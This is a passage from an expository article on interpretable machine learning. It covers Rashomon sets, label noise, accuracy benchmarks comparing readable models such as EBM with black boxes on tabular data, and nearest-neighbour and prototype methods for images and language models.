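{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best tree is wrong for 20% of cases and θ is 1%, the set contains every tree that is wrong for at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set. In these terms, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that accuracy and interpretability conflict when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

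Suppose a lender wants to predict how many dollars each borrower will leave unpaid. The best complex model is off by $400 on average, and the lender will accept any model that is off by at most $500. The argument then has four steps:

1. Assume that simple models approximate complex ones well. Here, for every good complex model there is a simple one whose prediction is within $50 of it for every borrower.
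2. If two models never differ by more than $50, their average errors can't differ by more than $50 either. Semenova and colleagues require this kind of smoothness from whatever measure of error the analyst uses.
3. The simple model closest to the best complex one is therefore off by at most $450 on average, so it belongs to the Rashomon set.
4. Now suppose there are four complex models with average errors of at most $450, and any two of them differ by more than $100 for some borrower. Each has a simple model within $50 of it, and no simple model can be that close to two of them. There must be at least four different simple models with average errors of at most $500.

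A larger Rashomon set has room for more complex models that are this far apart, so it must contain more simple ones. But whether an accurate simple model exists depends mainly on the first assumption, because a simple model that closely imitates the best black box is accurate whether the Rashomon set is large or small.

The size of the set of good models matters more when nobody knows where the simple models lie. Semenova and colleagues also consider simple models picked at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 5% of the complex models are good, the best of 104 random picks has at least a 99% chance of performing close to the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, the same chance requires 5,156 picks. They acknowledge that real simple models are not random picks. Most of the conditions in their theorems are also hard to check on real data.

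Researchers suggest checking indirectly whether an accurate simple model is likely to exist by trying several standard methods and seeing whether they perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to FICO's loan data. Seven methods had similar accuracies, although they relied on different features. Scrambling the column for the share of available credit each applicant had used raised the logistic regression's error by 23% but did not affect the two-layer additive model. A tree with seven leaves was about as accurate, at 72%.

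### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute the large number of good models partly to noise in the labels. Some noise is luck, and some comes from clerical errors. They cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. Their argument also has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable.
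2. Accuracy on the training data then becomes a worse guide to accuracy on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this on held-back data and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one, so there may be an even simpler model among them.

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random. A model with true accuracy a appears right when it is correct and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped, so its observed accuracy is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a.

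| | Clean labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, accuracy | 95% | 77% |
| Simple model, accuracy | 90% | 74% |
| Gap | 5 points | 3 points |
| Variance of the complex model's errors | 0.048 | 0.177 |

With a margin of four points, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set when the labels are clean and inside it when they are noisy. Noise also makes the difference in accuracy between the two models harder to detect. If the models make unrelated mistakes on the same 500 test cases, the gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points whether the labels are clean or noisy. The gap is therefore about three standard errors with clean labels but only 1.8 with noisy ones. The lender would need about 1,400 noisy cases to tell the models apart as clearly as with 500 clean ones.

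k-NN illustrates the second and third steps. Suppose the features would predict repayment perfectly, but 20% of the labels have been flipped. A 1-NN model scores 100% on its training data but only 68% on new cases, even with unlimited data, in line with the Cover-Hart bound. The correct rule scores 80% on both. An analyst who compares these results will prefer a model that can't memorise individual cases. As Semenova and colleagues flipped more labels in four real datasets, the CART tree depth that worked best on held-back data decreased.

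For the fourth step, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratio fell as trees became deeper or linear models used more features. They also proved this for trees under certain conditions, including that every leaf of every good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly. The number of good trees grows with depth, but the number of bad trees grows even faster.

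The ratio compares each model only with the best in its class, so a high ratio does not show that the class is accurate. For the rural lender in the section on trees, every tree that tests only income or only payment schedule is right half the time. The ratio for these trees is 100%, but a tree that tests both is always right. Evidence that simple models are accurate enough has to come from the held-back data in the third step.

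The lender's loss from choosing the simple model depends on the kind of noise. If the flipped labels are clerical errors, the complex model still classifies 95% of actual borrowers correctly and the simple one 90%, so the noise has only hidden a real difference. If the flips represent luck, no model can be right more than 80% of the time, and the real gap is three points. Random flips don't change which model is better in either case, so enough data would reveal the complex model's lead. The argument from noise is therefore most convincing when luck plays a large part and data is limited.

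Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. In tests on 12 datasets, the number of good decision trees generally rose as they flipped more of the labels, up to a quarter.

### Where the argument fails

Problems with little noise and a complicated true rule may have no accurate simple model. Suppose borrowers default when an odd number of conditions hold, as in the section on additive models, but with ten conditions instead of three. The features determine every outcome, but a tree needs 1,024 leaves to represent the rule, and a tree with eight leaves is right half the time.

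Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition, which she considers a low-noise problem because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. But simple models can still work on some low-noise problems. Rudin and colleagues point out that almost any method can read a standard set of handwritten digits, because the digits are easy to tell apart.

They use the same reasoning to explain why post hoc explanation usually involves a trade-off even when direct modelling does not. A lender who fits a small tree to actual repayments only has to match the predictable part of a noisy outcome. If the lender fits the tree to a black box's predictions instead, there is no noise, and the tree has to copy a complicated function.

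The theorems also use a technical meaning of "simple". One standard measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which a class of models can reproduce every possible set of labels. A linear model with 20 features has a VC dimension of 21, even if a neural network produced the features and nobody can say what they mean. 1-NN has an infinite VC dimension, because it can reproduce any labels for any number of distinct cases. Yet a person can easily look up the case behind each of its predictions. The theorems therefore don't show that an accurate k-NN model exists, or that the simple models they do predict are readable.

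Having many good models also does not guarantee that one of them is simple. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes a study in which he and his colleagues trained several copies of the same neural network, usually changing only the random starting weights. They did this for systems covering images, language and medical risk. The copies had nearly the same test accuracy, but on stress tests, such as pixelated images or pictures from a different type of camera, their results varied much more, sometimes ten times as much. So there can be many good models even for image recognition, where complex networks predict best. This supports the view that the assumption about approximation matters more than the size of the Rashomon set.

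D'Amour's results are also a reason not to assume that models with the same test accuracy are interchangeable. A simple model chosen to replace a black box may do better or worse than it when conditions change, but a person can at least read the simple model and look for patterns like the one for asthma in the pneumonia data. Averaging many models is not a sure solution, since D'Amour reports that the average can do worse on a stress test than the best single model.

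Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals even when conditions stay the same, and noise can increase that disagreement. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average disagreement between the different sets of predictions that good models make. For models whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's, the limit is about 13% of cases if the best model is wrong 5% of the time, and about 40% if it is wrong 25% of the time. So the noise that makes an accurate simple model more likely to exist can also make an applicant's result depend more on which good model the lender chooses.

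### The statistical cost of requiring readability

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, do not define interpretability. They assume only that someone has labelled some of the available models interpretable, and ask what happens when a learning algorithm may choose only from those. They divide a model's error into approximation error, which is the lowest error achievable by any model the algorithm may choose, and estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing with limited data.

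Restricting the choice to readable models can never reduce the approximation error, and may increase it, because the best model overall may not be among them. But the restriction can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to overfit. Accuracy goes up or down depending on which effect is larger. In the invented figures below, estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as in the standard bounds.

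| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, 1,000 cases | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Readable model, 1,000 cases | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Black box, 100,000 cases | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Readable model, 100,000 cases | 12% | 0.1% | 12.1% |

The readable model is better than the black box with 1,000 cases and worse with 100,000, so both sides of the dispute could report accurate results from different datasets. A tie between the two models may also not last as a lender collects more records. The black box improves even faster with more data when it can predict almost perfectly, because its estimation error may then be inversely proportional to the number of cases rather than to the square root of that number. This is another reason to expect complex models to do well on low-noise problems.

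An accurate readable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "lend if the applicant has steady income and low debt, or owns a home and has savings, or has a guarantor and a long work history". Under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find such a rule, even when one fits the data perfectly.

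The problem becomes easy if the rule may take a longer form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this or that or the other". With 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 such conditions. The computer can start with all of them and cross out any that at least one borrower who repaid does not meet. The remaining list gets every training case right, but it may contain thousands of conditions. Here the only disadvantage of the readable form is that it takes more computing time to find, which is also the obstacle for programs that search for optimal trees.

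### Simplicity and equity

Another objection is that simple models can be unfair as well as less accurate. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study models that simplify by ignoring some features and giving everyone who matches on the rest the same average score. Small trees and rule lists simplify this way, but an additive model that uses every column doesn't have to.

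In one of their examples, a college stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has 70 places and 200 applicants who are identical apart from their essays. Strong essays come from 50 of the 100 applicants in an advantaged group, but only 20 of the 100 in a disadvantaged group, perhaps because their schools had less money. The college wants students with strong essays and picks at random among applicants with the same score.

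| How the college ranks applicants | Admitted students with strong essays | Admitted students from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays | 35% | 50% |
| Ignores essays and prefers the advantaged group | 50% | 0% |
| Puts disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first | 48% | 60% |
| Reads every essay | 100% | 29% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results about such models. First, when one group is disadvantaged, some more complex ranking improves both accuracy and that group's share of places. In this example, the college can do this by ranking disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first. Second, simplifying creates a reason to discriminate. A college that ignores essays can admit stronger students by preferring the advantaged group, whereas a college that reads every essay learns nothing more from an applicant's group.

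The first result has two limitations. The ranking that improves on the simple one in both respects treats the two groups differently, which a college may be unwilling or legally unable to do. A college that reads every essay makes the most accurate decisions, but it admits fewer disadvantaged students than one that ignores essays. The theorem also doesn't establish the size of the improvement, which could be tiny if the ignored features contain little information.

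Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that each applicant's true value is a function of the features alone, and ask what is lost by simplifying that function. Rudin and colleagues cite this work as a case of approximating a fixed function, where a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is likely, and contrast it with learning from noisy labels. A lender sees only whether past borrowers repaid, not applicants' true values, and may not have enough data to estimate a more complex ranking reliably. This is a reasonable answer on accuracy, but the incentive to discriminate remains. If a lender leaves out a useful feature that differs between groups, group membership becomes useful for prediction, even when the simple model is almost as accurate overall as the black box.

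## How much accuracy simple models lose on tabular data

The arguments about noise and the number of good models suggest that accurate simple models should often exist, but they don't show how close such models usually come to the best black box in accuracy. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks, running many methods on the same datasets under the same rules and comparing the errors.

### Readable models compared with one another

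Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of inspectable models so far. They took their datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, as Hazard, Banerjee and their colleagues had done for the Howso method, but removed the artificial ones, which left 137 regression datasets and 79 classification datasets with two labels each. They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification. Four methods were used for both, so there were twelve in total.

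For each dataset, the models were trained on half of the rows, a quarter was used to choose the settings, and the remaining quarter was used for testing. This was repeated with three other divisions of the data. The settings were also restricted to keep the models readable, so trees, for example, could be at most six levels deep.

In regression, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. The next group consisted of symbolic regression; a linear model with added powers and products of features; and IGANN, an additive model that gets its curves from small neural networks. k-NN, single trees and plain linear models came last.

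Symbolic regression searches for a short formula, such as 0.3 × debt² / income, that predicts the label. It combines features using operations like addition, division and logarithms to generate many candidate formulas, keeps modifying the promising ones, and chooses one that balances fit against length.

EBM ranked higher than symbolic regression, but the difference in R² was not statistically significant. So for some regression problems, a lender may be able to replace EBM's curves with a one-line formula. Symbolic regression did less well relative to other methods on tables with many rows. Tripling the time limit on ten such tables made almost no difference, and the formulas stayed very short, so Billa and colleagues attribute this weakness to the penalty on formula length.

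The accuracy of k-NN varied more across regression datasets than that of any other method. It fell most on tables with many features and few rows, as expected from how distances behave with many features. Linear models were much less affected.

In classification, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats the features as unrelated within each class, did poorly. The results for the other five methods overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict the difference in accuracy between two methods from properties of a dataset, such as its size. It worked for most pairs of methods in regression but failed for most pairs in classification. Predicting loan default is a classification problem, so a lender has to try several readable models to find out which works best.

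Some of the sparser models took far longer to train. GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, produced trees that were much smaller than a greedy program's and only slightly less accurate, but it took about 100 times as long. IGANN was the slowest method of all in classification. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax", though it applies only to training, since a small tree is as quick to use as a large one.

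This study compares simple models only with one another, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between them and black-box models. EBM could be the most accurate of the simple models and still be much less accurate than boosted trees.

### Additive models and the usual alternatives

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and did 68,500 model runs in total. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

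A strict trade-off would mean that a more accurate model is always less interpretable, and a few additive models that match black boxes in accuracy are enough to refute that. Additive models could still be somewhat less accurate on average. Kruschel and colleagues also rated each model's interpretability, and Billa and colleagues object that these ratings put decision trees surprisingly low. That objection affects the interpretability ranking but not the accuracy results.

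### The TabArena benchmark

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that shows the size of the average loss more clearly. Its maintainers update a public leaderboard as new models appear. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images and other unsuitable data. The remaining datasets have about 500 to 100,000 training rows each. According to *Position* (2026), 30 have two labels, eight have more than two, and 13 are regression problems.

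Erickson and colleagues tested 16 kinds of model. For most of them they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then either picked the best or combined several into a weighted average. They report two main measures:

- Improvability is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's own, as a percentage of the model's error. If a model's error is 0.20 and the lowest error on that dataset is 0.17, its improvability is 15%. The benchmark averages this over all datasets, so lower is better.
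- Elo is a rating system from chess. A model gains points by having a lower error than another model on the same dataset, by whatever margin. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one.

The error is 1 minus the AUC for tasks with two labels, a measure of how good the predicted probabilities are for tasks with more than two, and the typical gap between predicted and true values for regression. In the table below, RealMLP is a neural network, and "tuned" means tuned and combined. The last column is a rough conversion from the average improvability figures.

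| Model | Improvability, default | Improvability, tuned | Elo, tuned | Error compared with tuned LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 12.4% | 6.4% | 1569 | 2% lower |
| LightGBM | 13.3% | 8.3% | 1532 | – |
| ModernNCA | 12.6% | 8.4% | 1435 | about equal |
| EBM | 16.0% | 14.4% | 1292 | 7% higher |
| Random forest | 21.0% | 14.9% | 1201 | 8% higher |
| Linear models | 32.7% | 30.6% | 919 | 32% higher |
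| k-NN | 54.1% | 45.3% | 684 | 68% higher |

Even RealMLP's figure is well above zero, because different methods perform best on different datasets. The fair comparison for EBM's 14.4% is therefore LightGBM's 8.3% rather than zero.

Suppose LightGBM has an AUC of 0.85 on a lender's table of loans, an error of 0.15. If the average gaps applied, EBM would have an AUC of about 0.84, a linear model 0.80 and k-NN 0.75. The average loss is therefore modest for an additive model like EBM but large for a linear model or basic k-NN.

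EBM is also about as accurate as a tuned random forest, so readable models now match the black box that Breiman defended in 2001, but newer black boxes are more accurate.

The EBM in the table is less readable than a single EBM because it averages models with different settings. In regression, the average of several additive models is also additive, so an analyst could average their curves, but in classification, averaging the models' probabilities does not give a simple sum of curves. A single EBM with one tuned setting performs only slightly worse, with an improvability of 15.0% compared with 14.4% for the averaged version.

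### Why k-NN scores so badly

The k-NN figure makes nearest-neighbour prediction look weaker than it is. Erickson and colleagues include k-NN as a simple baseline, and their version drops every categorical column and replaces missing numbers with zero. Five of the 51 datasets have only categorical features, so this version has nothing left to measure distance with. They also describe no rescaling for k-NN, although they rescale features for linear models.

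k-NN does much better when it is tuned more carefully. On 146 classification datasets, Banerjee and colleagues' tuned standard k-NN was less than three percentage points behind gradient boosting. Their datasets were different and often easier, so the data may explain part of the improvement. But ModernNCA, which also predicts by a weighted vote of past cases, was tested on the same 51 datasets as the k-NN baseline and has almost the same improvability as LightGBM. k-NN's loss of accuracy therefore comes from its distance measure and treatment of columns rather than from voting by neighbours. ModernNCA reduces that loss, but with a neural network that nobody can interpret.

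### Averages hide large gaps

A lender may lose more or less accuracy than the 7% average. The results that Elhadri and colleagues published with XNNTab show how much the gap can vary across seven datasets, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
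| Forest types | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Average of all seven | 0.580 | 0.758 | 0.827 |

Logistic regression trails XGBoost by 0.25 on average, but that average describes none of the datasets well. The gap is below 0.04 on three of them and above 0.4 on three others. A lender might accept logistic regression for the census data, but it would be nearly useless for the forest data. A single tree recovers most of the loss on the forest data, so a large gap for one simple model does not show that all simple models will fail.

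EBM follows a similar pattern in TabArena. Tuned EBM has a higher Elo than XGBoost with default settings (1292 compared with 1229), so it tends to win more often. But its improvability is worse (14.4% compared with 12.4%), probably because it loses by a wide margin on a few datasets, perhaps ones where the label depends on three or more features together. Some version of EBM also had the lowest error on two datasets, as many as LightGBM.

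### Ranks exaggerate small differences

Elo ratings and average ranks count wins and ignore the margin. LightGBM's 240-point Elo lead over EBM means it should win on about 80% of datasets. If it beat EBM by only 0.001 AUC on every dataset, its lead would be even larger, though the difference would be too small for a lender to notice. Gaps this small are common when the labels are noisy.

Improvability accounts for the margin, but it can also exaggerate small differences because it is relative to the model's own error. If the best model has an AUC of 0.998 and a readable one has 0.996, the readable model's improvability is 50% because the best model's error is half as large, yet both rank almost every pair of cases correctly. If the AUCs are 0.75 and 0.70, improvability is only 17%, though the practical difference is much greater.

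Combining different kinds of task into one rating is also a problem, because an error in dollars cannot be compared with an error in ranking borrowers. *Position* therefore analyses TabArena's three kinds of task separately instead of using the overall Elo.

### Tuning can create or remove a gap

With default settings, LightGBM and EBM have nearly the same Elo (1206 and 1202). After Erickson and colleagues tuned and ensembled each model, LightGBM led by 240 points. The difference in improvability grew from 2.7 to 6.1 percentage points, because LightGBM benefits more from tuning. The loss from choosing EBM, the readable model, therefore looks smaller in a study that uses default settings than in one that tunes both models.

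This is a reason to be cautious about studies that compare a new readable method with a black box run on fixed settings, as the tests of KernelICL and TICL3 did. Restricted settings can also make a readable model look worse than it is. Billa and colleagues allowed EBM at most two pairs of features and 200 rounds of training, which may have lowered its accuracy, though it still came first. An earlier study found that IGANN could beat EBM, which Billa and colleagues attribute to that study not letting EBM use any pairs.

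### What a fixed table leaves out

In a benchmark, every method receives the same finished table. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could improve the predictions and change how the methods rank. FICO's loan data is one of their 51 datasets, and in the earlier competition on that data, the form of the input affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

Better inputs can also help black boxes, so this does not automatically favour simple models. The advantage of simple models is that an analyst can read them, notice that something is wrong and correct the data, as Rudin's team did for New York's electrical grid. A benchmark cannot measure this benefit because it tests every model on the same data, with no corrections in between.

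Testing on a fixed dataset can reward a model's mistake. In the pneumonia records, the misleading link between asthma and survival also holds for the held-back patients. If a doctor removes the asthma term, the model becomes safer for deciding whom to send home, but its test score will probably fall slightly. A black box that keeps the pattern would then score slightly higher without being any more useful to the hospital.

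Measured accuracy also depends on how the test data are chosen. TabArena uses random splits, so the test rows come from the same period and sources as the training rows. A lender, however, wants to predict next year's loans, which may differ from last year's. After applying their other criteria, Erickson and colleagues found 68 datasets for which a random split was inappropriate, more than the 51 they kept. A random split on such data can overstate the accuracy of a model that has learned details of a particular period or customer.

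Some simple models also perform poorly under such changes. Billa and colleagues repeated their regression tests on held-back cases whose outcomes fell in a range missing from the training data. EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best three. Single trees and the linear model with powers and products fell in the ranking, while LASSO, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, held up better.

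### The lead of tabular foundation models

In the original TabArena results, tabular foundation models were strongest on small tables, and two of the three could not run on every dataset. TabICL handled only classification. TabPFNv2 accepted at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, which limited it to 33 of the 51 datasets. For the other 18, Erickson and colleagues substituted the results of an untuned random forest, which lowered TabPFNv2's overall rating.

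Newer models have far fewer gaps of this kind. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as it stood on June 10, 2026. These are the best ratings for each kind of model:

| Model | Elo, June 2025 | Elo, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1414 (version 2) | 1673 (version 3) |
| RealMLP | 1569 | 1513 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 1433 |
| XGBoost | 1446 | 1375 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1272 |
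| Linear models | 919 | 962 |

TabPFN-3 achieved its rating with default settings. The best single model led EBM by 277 rating points in 2025 and by 401 a year later, so the expected share of datasets on which EBM loses to the leader rose from 83% to 91%. The lead over linear models grew from 650 to 711 points. Tabular foundation models have therefore widened the gap between readable models and the most accurate black box on tables like these.

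The ratings from the two years are not exactly comparable, since a model's rating depends on which other models take part. LightGBM and XGBoost have the same listed running times on both leaderboards, which suggests that their results are unchanged, yet the gap between them shrank from 86 points to 58. LightGBM's lead over EBM also fell, from 240 points to 161, but this is therefore weak evidence that EBM has gained on boosted trees. If the scale has become more compressed, the increase in the gap between EBM and the leader probably understates how much further behind EBM now is.

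Codesota gives no error figures, so other tests are needed to estimate the size of the new lead in accuracy. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, TabICLv2 led an untuned CatBoost by about 2.4 percentage points, and TICL3 kept roughly half of that lead. CatBoost would probably have come closer with tuning. A lead of a point or two would be consistent with very frequent wins. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest foundation models have an overall win rate of about 83% on TabBench V2, a collection of 189 classification tasks, but the win rate doesn't give the margin either.

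The lead also depends on the kind of table. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes tests of 11 models on 142 datasets, chosen to include harder conditions than TabArena's. Some datasets required predictions about a later period. Others were grouped by source, such as a hospital, and models were tested on sources absent from the training data. Foundation models were best on small tables and on those where a random split was appropriate. They remained competitive on later periods and on tables with many features, up to 100,000 training rows. Boosted trees and neural networks trained on the table itself were better on grouped data and on larger tables.

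Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so they had no commercial reason to understate what foundation models can do. However, the result for large tables depends partly on how they scored the models. They did not run two of the three foundation models on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and used the results of an untuned random forest for those models instead. The comparison includes a linear model but neither EBM nor k-NN, so it can't show how much accuracy an additive model would lose in a new hospital or a later year.

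## Nearest-neighbour methods for images and language

A column such as debt means the same thing in every row of a table, but photographs have no such columns. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, each recording the brightness of one colour at one position. If the camera moves slightly, the same position shows a different part of the scene. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls images, sound and text "raw" data because a pixel or word is not useful on its own.

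Pixel-by-pixel distance can be a poor measure of how similar two images look. Suppose an image is a fine checkerboard of black pixels (0) and white pixels (1). If it shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, but every pixel changes by 1. A uniform mid-grey image (0.5) differs from the original by only 0.5 at every pixel, so 1-NN would match the checkerboard to the grey image instead of its own shifted copy. Small trees and additive models have a similar problem, because each question in a tree and each curve in an additive model refers to a fixed pixel.

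In language, nearly the same words can follow "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", although the two phrases share only a name, as Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalization through Memorization*. A model for images or text therefore usually needs a neural network to turn the input into an embedding. The similarity between embeddings is hard to inspect, as it is in tabular models that learn their neighbours, but images and text have no readable distance to use instead.

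### Looking up similar images

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tried to base a trained network's predictions on its training images. Their method works in five steps:

1. Run the new image through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose outputs are most similar.
3. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label.
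4. Make the same count for several hundred held-back images, using their true labels. The label's score is the share of those images with at least as many mismatches.
5. Predict the label with the highest score, and report that score as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network's four layers give 300 neighbours for a photo of a panda, and 20 of them are not pandas. If 60% of the held-back images have 20 or more mismatches, the credibility is 60%. If an attacker then makes tiny changes to the pixels so that the network predicts "school bus", the neighbours in the early layers may still be pandas while those in the later layers are buses, leaving about 150 mismatches for either label. If only 2% of the held-back images have that many, the credibility falls to 2%, a warning to the user that the prediction may be wrong.

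On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. For images unlike the training data, the method gave its predictions a credibility below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. The neighbours determine the prediction, but people are unlikely to look through 75 images for every layer.

*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler system from Google DeepMind that uses only the final embedding. It stores the embeddings and labels of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and classifies a new image by a vote among the labels of the nearest embeddings. The embeddings come from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

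| Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| k-NN vote | 83.5% |
| Linear classifier on the same embeddings | 86.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, given only the new image | 69.6% |

The k-NN vote makes about a fifth more errors than the linear classifier. Gemini, a large model that handles both images and text, makes fewer errors than either when given the neighbours, but they are then only an input to a black box, as in TabR.

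The simple vote keeps several of k-NN's practical advantages. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes without any training. The system classified about 87% of the new images correctly, and its accuracy on the old classes barely changed. Deleting a stored image removes its vote, but the image still has some influence if the embedding network was trained on it. Reducing the weight of stored images that had often voted for the wrong class raised accuracy to 84.1%.

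The neighbours can also help explain errors. In one case, the system labelled an image as a type of fence when the official label was "teddy bear". The neighbours looked reasonable, which suggests a problem with the labels. Geirhos and colleagues show five neighbours for each example, but many more can vote. Their preferred rule gives each neighbour a weight of 1/(rank + 2), so the first five of 100 neighbours have only about a third of the total weight.

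Researchers still use k-NN votes to measure the quality of image embeddings. *Growing to See* (2026) tests its networks on ImageNet this way, with between 10 and 200 neighbours. Researchers need only the accuracy for this purpose, so they don't have to look at the neighbours.

### Matching parts of an image

As with tables, a list of neighbours doesn't show which features made them the nearest. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of images.

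In their main test, ProtoPNet identified 200 species of bird. It divides a photo into a grid of 49 overlapping regions and computes an embedding for each. It also has 2,000 prototypes, ten per species. These start as arbitrary lists of numbers, but during training the program replaces each one with the embedding of the closest region in a real photo of the same species. A prototype might then be the head of one particular sparrow. ProtoPNet finds the region of the new photo closest to each prototype and calculates

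similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. In one example, a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the head of another clay-coloured sparrow, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.02. Its similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow was 1.447, or a squared distance of about 0.31. The species' total is a weighted sum of similarities, so it works much like a points-based score.

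Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the original network. All the photos were cropped to show just the bird.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

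ProtoPNet was on average 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the networks it was compared with. It was more accurate than the two oldest networks and up to 3.5 points less accurate than the others. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined model has 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photos, a combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best competing model reached 86.5%.

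*Interpretable Machine Learning* cites ProtoPNet among networks that gain interpretability without losing accuracy, even on difficult image benchmarks. These results come fairly close to supporting that claim, if one accepts that the matches are interpretable. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that specially designed noise or slight distortions from JPEG compression could mislead ProtoPNet's matching. Two regions can therefore be close in the embedding without looking alike.

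In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the matches. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's similarity scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no statistically significant relationship. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when rating vague ideas on a fine scale, and that the study hid the strength of each match. Unreliable ratings would lower the correlation, but they can't explain the effects of noise and compression.

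Even a convincing match doesn't show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on such models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list this among many open problems, along with redundant prototypes and prototypes that represent the background instead of the object. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell, and 42 of the 53 are about images. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that the models have not become a competitive alternative to post hoc explanation. Work on them continues, however, and *OPAL* (2026) replaces ProtoPNet's complicated training procedure with a single stage.

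### Predicting words from stored text

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Khandelwal and colleagues combined an ordinary language model with nearest neighbours to make kNN-LM. For every position in a body of text, the computer stores an embedding of the preceding text and the token that came next. To make a prediction, it finds the 1,024 stored positions closest to the current text and gives each a weight of e raised to minus its squared distance. It adds up the weights for each token, converts them to probabilities, and mixes the result with the network's own prediction:

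p = λ × p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) × p(network)

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best value of λ, the weight on the neighbours' probability, was 0.25. With that weight, if the network gives a word a probability of 10% and the neighbours give it 60%, the final probability is 22.5%.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which applies the formula for the effective number of neighbours to next tokens. A perplexity of 16 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Adding neighbours from the network's own training text reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a model based on counts of short word sequences reduced it by only about 0.2, which supports the view that matching raw words is not enough.

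In another test, they trained a network on 100 million tokens, then let it look up neighbours in a collection of about three billion tokens. This network's perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a network trained on the whole collection. Looking up the text therefore worked better than training on it, at least for networks of this size.

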